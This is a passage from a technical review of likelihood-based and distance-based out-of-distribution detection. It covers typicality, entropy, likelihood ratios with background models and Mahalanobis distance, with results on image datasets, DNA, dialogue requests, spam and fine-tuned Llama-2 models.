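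The first term is the density of the transformed image $f(x)$ under a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The second measures how much the network stretches space around $x$. For house numbers, the first term was slightly lower than for CIFAR-10, as Bishop's argument would predict, but the second was much higher. But a version of Glow built to stretch space equally for every image also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

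Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the result for that version. If two datasets have the same mean, the gap in their average log-likelihoods depends approximately on the curvature of the log-density, which is negative here, times the difference in their variances. The dataset with the lower variance therefore gets the higher average likelihood. The variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, so SVHN scores higher whatever values the network's weights take. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They checked this by fading images towards mid-grey, which lowers their variance, and the likelihoods rose.

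### Raw likelihood in language models

A language model's likelihood for an input is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the input's tokens, calculated the same way as the sequence probability of an answer. Zhang and colleagues used it to score unfamiliarity, treating inputs with lower likelihood as less familiar. They tested this on Llama-2 and Mistral, two families of open models from 2023, with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set. The table gives the AUROC for several kinds of novel text.

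| Novel text | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K (image captions) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| NewsCategory (news items) | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 6.3% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 75.5% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

On SST-2, the score ranks inputs in almost exactly the wrong order, flagging newsgroup posts instead of film-review sentences. Reversing its sign would raise the SST-2 result from 0.8% to 99.2% but lower the IMDB result from 75.5% to 24.5%.

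These results do not quite test Bishop's proposal, which calls for a density fitted to the reference set. Judging by the paper's notation, Zhang and colleagues took the likelihood from the pretrained model rather than from the copy they fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, though they never say so explicitly. A pretrained model gives high likelihood to any text that is predictable given its whole training corpus, whether or not that text resembles newsgroup posts.

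Length is probably the cause of the very low figures. Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by another probability, and Zhang and colleagues mention no correction for the number of tokens. If each token of ordinary prose adds about 3 units of negative log-likelihood, a 20-token sentence totals 60 and a 300-token post totals 900. Even if the sentence were twice as surprising per token, its total would be only 120. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the figures to length, noting that the newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE. The IMDB result fits this explanation, because full film reviews often run to hundreds of words. However, they report no test in which length was held constant, so the explanation remains unproven. Dividing by the number of tokens, or cutting every text to the same length, would show how much of the effect is due to length.

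Raw likelihood did much better on other data. On requests to dialogue systems, where familiar and novel texts are both short, its AUROC was at least 96% on ROSTD, between 91% and 94% on SNIPS and about 82% on CLINC. On text-message spam it reached 96%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the misspellings spammers use to get past filters. On two collections of email spam it reached only 72% and 55% with the smaller Llama. A pretrained model's likelihood therefore seems to work when the novel text is odder or longer than the familiar text, which a developer can't count on.

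### Likely sequences and typical ones

An input can have the highest probability and still be strange. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The single most probable sequence is all heads, with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails has probability $0.9^{90} \times 0.1^{10}$, which is smaller by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so exactly ten tails come up 13% of the time, and between five and fifteen come up 94% of the time.

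*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), one of several papers that trace the idea to Bishop, describes his rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. For the coin, this rule flags sequences with too many tails and accepts a sequence of all heads as the most familiar.

High-dimensional densities behave the same way. The density of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 55, and the log-density is $d/2 = 1{,}536$ higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Flat images correspond to all heads. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their models gave such images the highest density but never generated them.

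For language models, the nearest equivalent is repetitive text. In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues reported that GPT-2, an early large language model, gave a repeated phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. Zhang and colleagues show a case of the same tendency, in which a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on mathematics answered a general-knowledge question by writing nearly the same sentence over and over.

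Correcting for length does not remove this problem. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a negative log-likelihood of 3 nats per token the first time it appears and 0.1 nats per token on each of 19 repeats. The whole text then totals $30 + 19 = 49$ nats over 200 tokens, or about 0.25 per token, so its perplexity is about 1.3, compared with 20 for the sentence alone. A detector that flags high perplexity would rate the repeated version as far more familiar than ordinary prose.

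### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether inputs are about as likely as familiar ones usually are. The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose negative log-probability is close to its average, the entropy $H$. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their test computes

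$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\ln p(x_m) - H \right|$$

and flags the batch if $\hat{\epsilon}$ is too large. They estimate $H$ by averaging $-\ln p$ over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out familiar data and recording how far those stray from $H$.

For the coin, $H$ is 32.5. The all-heads sequence has a negative log-probability of 10.5, so $\hat{\epsilon}$ is 22 and the test flags it. Any sequence with exactly ten tails has an $\hat{\epsilon}$ of zero.

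Their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar batches. With Fashion-MNIST as the familiar data, it flagged 14% of batches of two handwritten digits and all batches of ten. A chatbot usually has to judge one question at a time, so the results on batches of ten are of limited use unless successive messages from one user count as a batch.

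Nalisnick and colleagues also report that their test fails when two sets of inputs have matching likelihoods, because neither a one-sided nor a two-sided threshold can then separate them. PixelCNN trained on clothing gave images of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the batches of letters, even with 25 images in each. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces. Likewise, in the coin example, ten tails followed by ninety heads suggests that someone swapped coins, but that sequence has exactly the same probability as any other sequence of a hundred flips with ten tails.

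On the newsgroup data, a two-sided test would probably detect the film-review sentences, because nearly all of them have higher likelihoods than the posts. It would be less effective on the IMDB reviews, whose likelihoods overlap with those of the posts.

### Failure with a perfect model

The coin example assumes that the model is exactly right. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that likelihood can fail on real data for the same reason. If inputs come from a distribution $Q$ and the model is $P_\theta$, the average log-likelihood is

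$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\ln p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ is from the model, which is what a detector needs. The second is the entropy of the incoming data, which does not depend on the model. A simple dataset has low entropy, which can more than offset its distance from the model. The table applies the formula to 100 tosses, with a perfect model of the 90% coin.

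| Source of the tosses | Divergence from the model | Entropy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% coin | 0 | 32.5 | −32.5 |
| A coin with 99% heads | 7.1 | 5.6 | −12.7 |
| A fair coin | 51.1 | 69.3 | −120.4 |

When the model describes the 90% coin, tosses of the unfamiliar 99% coin look much more familiar than the 90% coin's own tosses, while tosses of a fair coin are easy to detect as unfamiliar. If the model describes the 99% coin instead, that coin's own tosses have an average log-likelihood of −5.6 and the 90% coin's tosses average −47.0, so the 90% coin can be detected. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same one-way pattern between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

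The effect of text length on likelihood is arguably a special case of the effect of entropy. There are far fewer plausible 20-token sentences than plausible 300-token posts, so a collection of short sentences has lower entropy and a higher average likelihood under almost any model.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also use the formula to criticise the typicality test, which accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not of the incoming data. A dataset with a larger divergence and a smaller entropy can have the same average log-likelihood as the familiar data and pass the test. However, they only infer that CIFAR-10 has more entropy than SVHN from how complicated the images look, and they acknowledge that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Nobody in this exchange has measured how much of the 3,300-bit gap the difference in entropy explains.

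Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2020, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise, that even a perfect density would be unreliable because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range. Recording $u = x^2$ instead gives $u$ a density of $1/(2\sqrt{u})$. The point $x = 0.1$ now has a density of 5 and the point $x = 0.9$ a density of 0.56. The two points had equal density before, but the first now has nine times the density of the second, so a threshold could flag only the second as unfamiliar even though the data have not changed.

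This objection applies to continuous densities, such as Glow's, but not to language models, which assign probabilities to discrete strings. Relabelling the strings one-to-one doesn't change their probabilities, so the failures on newsgroup posts must have another cause. The failures of Nalisnick and colleagues' PixelCNN must also have another cause, because that model assigned a probability to each discrete pixel value.

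### Errors in the fitted model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the failure to the models instead. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report their argument, the typical-set explanation works only if the two datasets overlap, so that a house number is a possible but unusual draw from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. If house numbers cannot occur in that distribution, a perfect model gives them a density of zero, and the divergence is infinite, so no difference in entropy can offset it. Since real models give house numbers a high density, they must have estimated the distribution badly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that this may be part of the explanation.

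*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) makes a related point with a one-dimensional example. The best fit of a single Gaussian to data in two narrow clusters, at −1 and +1, has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density peaks at 0, where there are no data. Developers would not notice this by measuring likelihood on held-out data, the usual check, because those data also sit in the two clusters.

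Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, tested a version of this idea. Flows and variational autoencoders usually map all data onto one Gaussian, called the prior, even when the data fall into separate groups. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained models on images of trousers and sneakers, using either one Gaussian or a mixture of two. With the mixture, the average negative log-likelihood that Glow gave to handwritten digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, so the digits became much less likely under the model.

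But when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on trousers alone or sneakers alone, for which one Gaussian should be enough, the model still gave the digits high likelihoods. They call this result somewhat surprising, and it suggests that a mismatched prior is at most part of the cause. They also used small subsets of the data, because covering all the images would take many clusters. PixelCNN's failure is even harder to explain this way, because PixelCNN has no such prior.

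A more general error is that models learn the wrong features. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and generic transformations that would suit almost any image. Altering the network's layers to encourage it to learn the content of the training images improved detection.

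Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, measured how much local detail contributes to an image model's likelihoods. They trained two PixelCNNs on CIFAR-10, a standard one and a restricted one that predicts each pixel only from those within three rows and columns of it. On new CIFAR-10 images the full model scored 3.12 bits per dimension and the restricted one 3.25, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. On photographs of house numbers both scored 2.13. Learning larger structures therefore improved the score by 0.13 bits on CIFAR-10 and made no difference on house numbers. This favours the familiar images, but far too little to offset the 1.12-bit advantage that house numbers already had under the restricted model.

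In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five Glow models and got almost the same gap. Averaging might be expected to help if each model made its own errors, so the result suggests that all such models share an error or that the gap comes from a property of likelihood itself. Choi and Jang proposed a score that also uses several models and reported good results, but Nalisnick and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they could not reproduce them.

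The dispute over why likelihood fails to measure familiarity has outlasted the models that started it. *Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still presents typical sets, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations.

If estimation error is the cause, better models should eventually make Bishop's rule work, but if entropy is the cause, the rule would fail even with a perfect model. For images, which explanation applies depends on whether a house number could ever be drawn from CIFAR-10. For text, the case against the rule looks stronger, because nearly any sentence could appear as a newsgroup post. Suppose a perfect model of the posts gave a film-review sentence a probability of $10^{-40}$, since hardly anyone would post just that. At 3 nats per token, a particular 300-token post would have a probability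 of only about $10^{-390}$, because it is one of an enormous number of possible posts. Bishop's rule would therefore treat the film-review sentence as more familiar than the post. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this effect of length, and another approach is to compare the likelihood with that of a second model.

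## The view that likelihood works against a background model

Papers call the second model a background model and use its likelihood as a stand-in for the probability of the input under some unfamiliar source. Many present comparing the two likelihoods as a fix for raw likelihood. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue instead that a ratio of two likelihoods is the correct test, and that raw likelihood is a special case of it with a poorly chosen second model.

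### The best test when both sources are known

Suppose a developer knows the distribution $p_{\text{in}}$ of familiar inputs and the distribution $p_{\text{out}}$ of unfamiliar ones. Any detector flags some set of inputs. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of that set under $p_{\text{in}}$, and its detection rate is the probability of the set under $p_{\text{out}}$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate than one that flags the inputs with the largest

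$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The proof is an exchange argument. Let $A$ be the set of inputs with $r(x) > \lambda$, and let a rival detector flag a different set $B$ with the same false-alarm rate. The inputs only in $A$ then have the same total probability under $p_{\text{in}}$ as the inputs only in $B$. Under $p_{\text{out}}$, the inputs only in $A$ have more than $\lambda$ times that probability and those only in $B$ have at most $\lambda$ times it, so $A$ catches at least as many unfamiliar inputs. This holds at every false-alarm rate, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

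If the familiar coin from the previous section lands heads 90% of the time and the unfamiliar one 99%, each head multiplies $r$ by 1.1 and each tail divides it by 10. A run of 100 heads has the highest likelihood of any 100-flip sequence under the familiar coin's model, but its ratio is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Flagging every 100-flip sequence with $r > 1$, those with three tails or fewer, catches 98% of the unfamiliar coin's sequences and wrongly flags 0.8% of the familiar coin's.

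Zhang and Wischik also derive the ratio from Bayes' rule. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is unfamiliar, then

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, r(x)}}.$$

The probability rises with $r$, so both arguments give the same ranking. The formula also accounts for how rare unfamiliar sequences are. A sequence with three tails has a ratio of about 10, but if 1% of sequences come from the unfamiliar coin, it has only a 9% chance of being unfamiliar.

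A fair coin gives every sequence of 100 tosses the same probability, so it matches the uniform source implicit in raw likelihood. Bishop's rule is therefore the best possible test for a fair coin, which it detected easily, but a bad test for the 99% coin.

The lemma is of limited practical help because nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$. Developers have to substitute a proxy, and Zhang and Wischik show that many existing detectors amount to different proxies. Even the entropy $H$ of a classifier's label probabilities, a confidence score, is equivalent to a likelihood ratio if the proxy is proportional to $e^{H} p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Zhang and Wischik know of no work on what such a distribution would look like. The same construction would turn almost any positive score into a likelihood ratio, so the lemma alone gives no reason to prefer one detector over another. The choice of background model has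 to be justified by how closely it resembles the unfamiliar inputs that actually arrive.

### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at the ratio while working on how to identify bacteria from fragments of DNA. Researchers keep discovering new classes of bacteria, so a classifier will be given fragments from classes it was never trained on. Ren and colleagues trained a small language model (an LSTM, an older type of network than those used in current chatbots) on DNA from ten known classes, with the letters A, C, G and T as its vocabulary. Its likelihood barely separated known from new classes, with an AUROC of 62.6%. Likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C in a fragment, which varies widely among bacteria and does little to distinguish one class from another.

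Their explanation is that an input $x$ has a background part $x_B$, which follows statistics common to the whole population, and a semantic part $x_S$, which follows patterns specific to the familiar data. In an image these might be the backdrop and the object, and in a text the common function words and the words that carry the topic. If the two parts are independent, $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. With $p_0$ as the background model, the logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms:

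$$\ln \frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)} = \underbrace{\ln \frac{p_0(x_B)}{p(x_B)}}_{\approx\, 0} + \ln \frac{p_0(x_S)}{p(x_S)}.$$

The first term vanishes if both models predict the background equally well. The second is useful if the familiar model has learned patterns that the background model has not. The cancellation happens inside the ratio, so nobody has to decide which pixels or words belong to the background. Ren and colleagues put the familiar model in the numerator, which reverses the sign.

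Suppose a model of clothing images scores a shirt image's 400 background pixels at −0.5 nats each and its 384 shirt pixels at −4 each, for a total of −1,736. It scores a handwritten digit's 650 background pixels at −0.5 and its 134 stroke pixels at −6, for a total of −1,129, so raw likelihood rates the digit as more familiar. A background model gives the same scores except on the shirt pixels, which it scores at −5, so its totals are −2,120 for the shirt and −1,129 for the digit. Subtracting these from the first model's totals gives a log ratio of 384 for the shirt and 0 for the digit, and the digit now looks less familiar. These numbers are invented, but Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern, with ratios for digits concentrated around zero and ratios for clothing mostly on the familiar side.

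They trained the background model as a second copy of the network on randomly mutated data. Each position in the input had a probability $\mu$ of changing to one of the other possible values, which destroys specific patterns but preserves overall statistics. In some versions they also penalised large weights. At $\mu = 0$ the two models are the same and the ratio carries no information. For DNA, at $\mu = 0.75$ all four letters become equally likely, so the background is uniform and the ratio reduces to raw likelihood. Rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments.

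| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, raw likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| DNA of bacteria known before 2011 | DNA of bacteria found after 2016 | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The image results reverse the failures that Nalisnick and colleagues reported. The DNA result is more modest. The method still put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, but it beat every other method in the comparison, including the classifier's confidence (63.4% of pairs in the right order) and the averaged predictions of twenty classifiers (69.5%). New classes were easier to detect when they were genetically further from the known ones.

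Two details limit what these results prove. Ren and colleagues chose $\mu$ using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they also show that simulated data can be used instead. In theory, a classifier trained to tell familiar inputs from mutated ones should recover the same ratio, but theirs scored only 45.5% on the digits. They suggest that it learned to spot mutations, which real unfamiliar inputs don't contain. The ratio's success therefore depends both on the lemma and on how the density models generalise.

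### Compressed size as a background

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used ordinary file compression instead of a neural network as the background model. They smoothed images of random noise in steps until each was a single colour, and the likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step. Across twelve image datasets, the compressed size of an image and its likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.9 or stronger.

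Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A compressor that stores an input in $L$ bits in effect assigns it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so $S$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model. A plain image gets a high probability from both the trained model and the compressor, so the ratio cancels its advantage. With the FLIF compressor, Glow's AUROC rose from 8.3% to 95.0% for house numbers against CIFAR-10, and from 2.4% to 100% for single-colour images.

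The gain was smaller when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, Glow's AUROC rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, but PixelCNN++'s rose only from 52.6% to 53.5%. The results also depended on the choice of compressor, although Serrà and colleagues call their score parameter-free. With clothing as the familiar data and Glow as the model, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 99.7% with FLIF but 49.3%, no better than chance, with JPEG2000. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, JPEG2000 was slightly better than FLIF at detecting house numbers. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later extended the complexity correction to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

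Zhang and Wischik treat the restricted PixelCNN of the previous section as another background model. On CIFAR-10, the full model gains about 400 bits per image over it. That gain is tiny compared with the house numbers' overall advantage in likelihood, but the ratio of the two models' likelihoods cancels that advantage and leaves only the gain.

### Background models for text

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, extended the method to language, specifically to requests sent to dialogue systems. They trained one LSTM on the familiar requests and another on copies with random words replaced. They tried drawing the replacements with equal probability for every word, in proportion to word frequency, and in proportion to the square root of word frequency.

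They also tested a generative classifier, which learns the probability $p(x \mid y)$ of a text given each label. Summing over the labels gives a likelihood for the input, $p(x) = \sum_y p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. In their experiments, this likelihood, with or without a background correction, did better than the simple likelihood and ratio.

Gangal and colleagues built ROSTD to test detection on realistic unfamiliar requests. Annotators saw examples of the intents a system supported and wrote about 4,600 sensible English requests outside them, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Most earlier benchmarks held out some of the existing intents instead, and Gangal and colleagues found these easier to detect.

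Word substitution produces broken sentences, and few users send those. A pretrained language model is a more natural stand-in for what people write, and a developer who has fine-tuned one already has both models. Zhang and colleagues therefore use

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)},$$

where $\theta$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta'$ the weights after fine-tuning on the reference set. Their assumption is that unfamiliar inputs are ordinary human language from outside the reference set.

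Take the flight-booking system again, with invented token probabilities for two requests.

| Token | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| my | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| seat | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| assignment | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| **Whole request** | 0.00000001 | 0.000006 | 0.0017 |
| Tell | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| me | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
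| joke | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| **Whole request** | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 10 |

Both models give the joke request the higher likelihood, because its wording is more common. The ratio correctly ranks the seat request higher, because fine-tuning made it 600 times more probable and the joke request ten times less probable. Tokens that both models predict equally well, such as "me", contribute a factor of 1 to the ratio.

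The ratio should also remove most of the advantage that repetitive text has under raw likelihood, since both models easily predict the twentieth copy of a sentence. Length still matters, but now because the gain from fine-tuning adds up over tokens. If fine-tuning adds an average of 0.3 nats per familiar token, a 300-token post gains 90 nats and a ten-token question gains only 3, which a single odd word can cancel.

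### Results on far, near and spam text

With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, the ratio from Llama-2 7B had an AUROC of 100.0% against film-review sentences, full film reviews, sentence pairs, image captions and news items, where raw likelihood had scored between 0.2% and 75.5%. Mistral's ratios had AUROCs of at least 99.5%. The ratio worked equally well on full reviews and short sentences, so length was no longer a problem. These pairs are also easy for other methods, as Uppaal and colleagues had already reached 99% or more on them using distances between the hidden states of a much smaller model.

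Requests to dialogue systems are a harder test. Zhang and colleagues reran Gangal and colleagues' method on the same data. They also reran a 2022 method by Jin, Gao and colleagues that uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart. None of the methods in the table uses intent labels.

| Dataset | Raw likelihood (Llama-2 7B) | Ratio (Llama-2 7B) | Gangal and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
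|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| CLINC | 82.1% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 90.2% |

The ratio was the best of the four on all three datasets, though its lead over contrastive learning was small on ROSTD and CLINC. On CLINC, with a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it still misclassified 38% of the other.

Spam is a useful test of the assumption behind the method, because spammers don't always write ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on legitimate messages and treated spam as the unfamiliar text. In a second version, they also fine-tuned the background model on spam.

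| Collection | Raw likelihood | Ratio, no spam seen | Ratio, background fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 96.0% | 86.6% | 100.0% |
| SpamAssassin (email) | 96.4% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| Enron (email) | 72.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Ling (email) | 55.2% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

All of these figures are for Llama-2 7B. The ratio was far better than raw likelihood on Enron and Ling but worse on text messages. Misspellings in the text messages help raw likelihood but hurt the ratio, because a background model of ordinary language also assigns them low probability. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for SpamAssassin, which contains headers and other structured data. When unfamiliar inputs look like garbled characters, a uniform background is closer to their true distribution than a pretrained model is. The last column fits the lemma just as well. With a background trained on the actual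 unfamiliar source, the ratio was nearly perfect on all four collections and competitive with classifiers trained on labelled spam. However, this was no longer a test for unforeseen inputs, because the developer had to know what the spam looked like.

### Questions that are too short to judge

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could detect questions from outside a model's field when the model had been fine-tuned to answer questions in that field. They argue that questions are often too short for the likelihood ratio to work, so they let the fine-tuned model answer first. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems, worked out what percentage of states have them. An answer like that might show that the question is from outside the model's field, even if the question alone is too short to show it.

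For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, they compute four ratios, each with the pretrained likelihood on top:

$$S_q = \frac{p_\theta(q)}{p_{\theta'}(q)}, \quad S_a = \frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\theta'}(a)}, \quad S_{q,a} = \frac{p_\theta(q,a)}{p_{\theta'}(q,a)}, \quad S_{a \mid q} = \frac{S_{q,a}}{S_q}.$$

The first scores the question alone, the second the answer alone, the third the two together, and the fourth the answer given the question. Besides MetaMath, they tested Llama-2 models adapted to law and to medicine. The table gives the AUROC for separating BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions, from familiar questions in each model's own field.

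| Ratio | MetaMath 7B | Law model | Medicine model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 13.0% | 38.7% | **92.7%** |
| Answer | 61.4% | **88.8%** | 80.1% |
| Question and answer | 63.6% | 26.9% | 90.7% |
| Answer given question | **75.1%** | 13.1% | 35.2% |

The best ratio differed from model to model. On MetaMath, the ratio for the answer given the question performed best in all eight comparisons with BoolQ and SQuAD (a collection of reading-comprehension questions), with AUROCs between 61% and 75%. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless name the answer ratio as the consistent winner. It was the most dependable of the four, falling below 50% only once, at 49.6%, whereas the ratio that performed best on MetaMath scored 0.5% in one test of the law model. A developer who could test only on familiar questions could not tell which ratio to use.

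The shortness of the questions does not fully explain MetaMath's AUROC of 13% on questions alone. Short questions carry little information, which should push the AUROC towards 50%, but 13% means the score consistently ranks inputs the wrong way round. One possible cause is that fine-tuning slightly lowered the per-token probability of all questions. The mathematics problems are longer, so their total probability would fall the most and they would look the least familiar. Zhang and colleagues do not test this. The answer ratio has a different weakness on MetaMath, because an answer full of percentages resembles the fine-tuning text even when the question was about power plants.

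Scoring the answer also gives up an advantage of likelihood, that a system could reject an input before responding to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to route questions instead, with the fine-tuned model answering those in its field and the general model answering the rest.

### Two models and a choice of background

The ratio requires the token probabilities of two models for every input, so it takes an extra pass, and users of commercial models that don't provide these probabilities can't compute it. Its results also depend on the assumptions built into the background model. Using JPEG2000 and FLIF as backgrounds led to opposite conclusions about the same digits, and a pretrained background model that worked on Enron's spam did worse on text messages than using no background model.

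The effect of model size is less settled. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jin and colleagues tried the ratio in 2022 with GPT-2 and a fine-tuned copy, and found it inferior to contrastive learning. Zhang and colleagues reply that the ratio improves with scale, but their results support this only in part. They report no models smaller than 7 billion parameters, and going from 7 to 13 billion left the CLINC figure almost unchanged (91.7% and 91.5%) and lowered the SMS figure from 86.6% to 81.0%. The models also date from 2023.

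The ratio was most clearly behind a method that uses labels. On CLINC, a detector that Podolskiy and colleagues published in 2021 reached an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 91.7% for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such a method benefits from the dataset's 150 intents, far more than the handful in SNIPS, where the ratio did better. Podolskiy and colleagues' detector measures Mahalanobis distance between hidden states and uses no likelihoods. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term from that distance, much as the ratio does with likelihood.

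## The view that distance between hidden states measures familiarity

Likelihoods and likelihood ratios score the exact string a user typed. "Change my seat" and "could I sit somewhere else" are the same request to a flight-booking system, but they share no words, and a language model may give them very different probabilities. A classifier fine-tuned on such requests should give them similar hidden states, because its final layer has to produce the same label for both. Supporters of distance-based detectors argue that hidden states are better for measuring novelty because training has removed much of the variation in wording that makes token probabilities noisy. On this view, an input whose hidden state is far from every familiar one is probably new in a way that matters for the task.

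One weakness of this argument is that training can also remove the features that would mark an input as unfamiliar. A film-review classifier only needs to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so it could give an angry letter about a tax bill almost the same hidden state as a negative review. Much of the research therefore concerns which hidden states to use as well as how to measure distance between them.

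### From token vectors to a distance

A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ vectors at each layer, and most detectors begin by reducing them to one, a step called pooling. Some take the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, which classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa pass to their classification layer. Others average all the token vectors:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions. A text with token vectors (2, 1), (4, −1) and (3, 0) would have the average (3, 0), and one with token vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 1) would have the average (0, 1.5).

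The developer then runs the $N$ texts of the reference set through the network, pools each one in the same way, and computes their mean and covariance:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^\top.$$

The unfamiliarity score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Most papers leave out the square root, which does not affect the ranking:

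$$M(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

Suppose familiar texts have mean (0, 0) and covariance $\Sigma$ = diag(4, 0.25), so their standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The point (3, 0) scores $9/4 = 2.25$ and the point (0, 1.5) scores $2.25/0.25 = 9$. The first point is twice as far from the centre in ordinary distance, but it scores lower because it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while the second is three. When the axes are correlated, the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ correct for that as well.

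The score is also a likelihood. The negative log-density of a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is

$$-\ln p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} M(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi,$$

and the last two terms are the same for every input. In the example they add up to 1.84, so the two points have negative log-densities of 2.96 and 6.34, and the Gaussian is about 29 times denser at the first point. A threshold on Mahalanobis distance is therefore Bishop's rule applied to hidden states.

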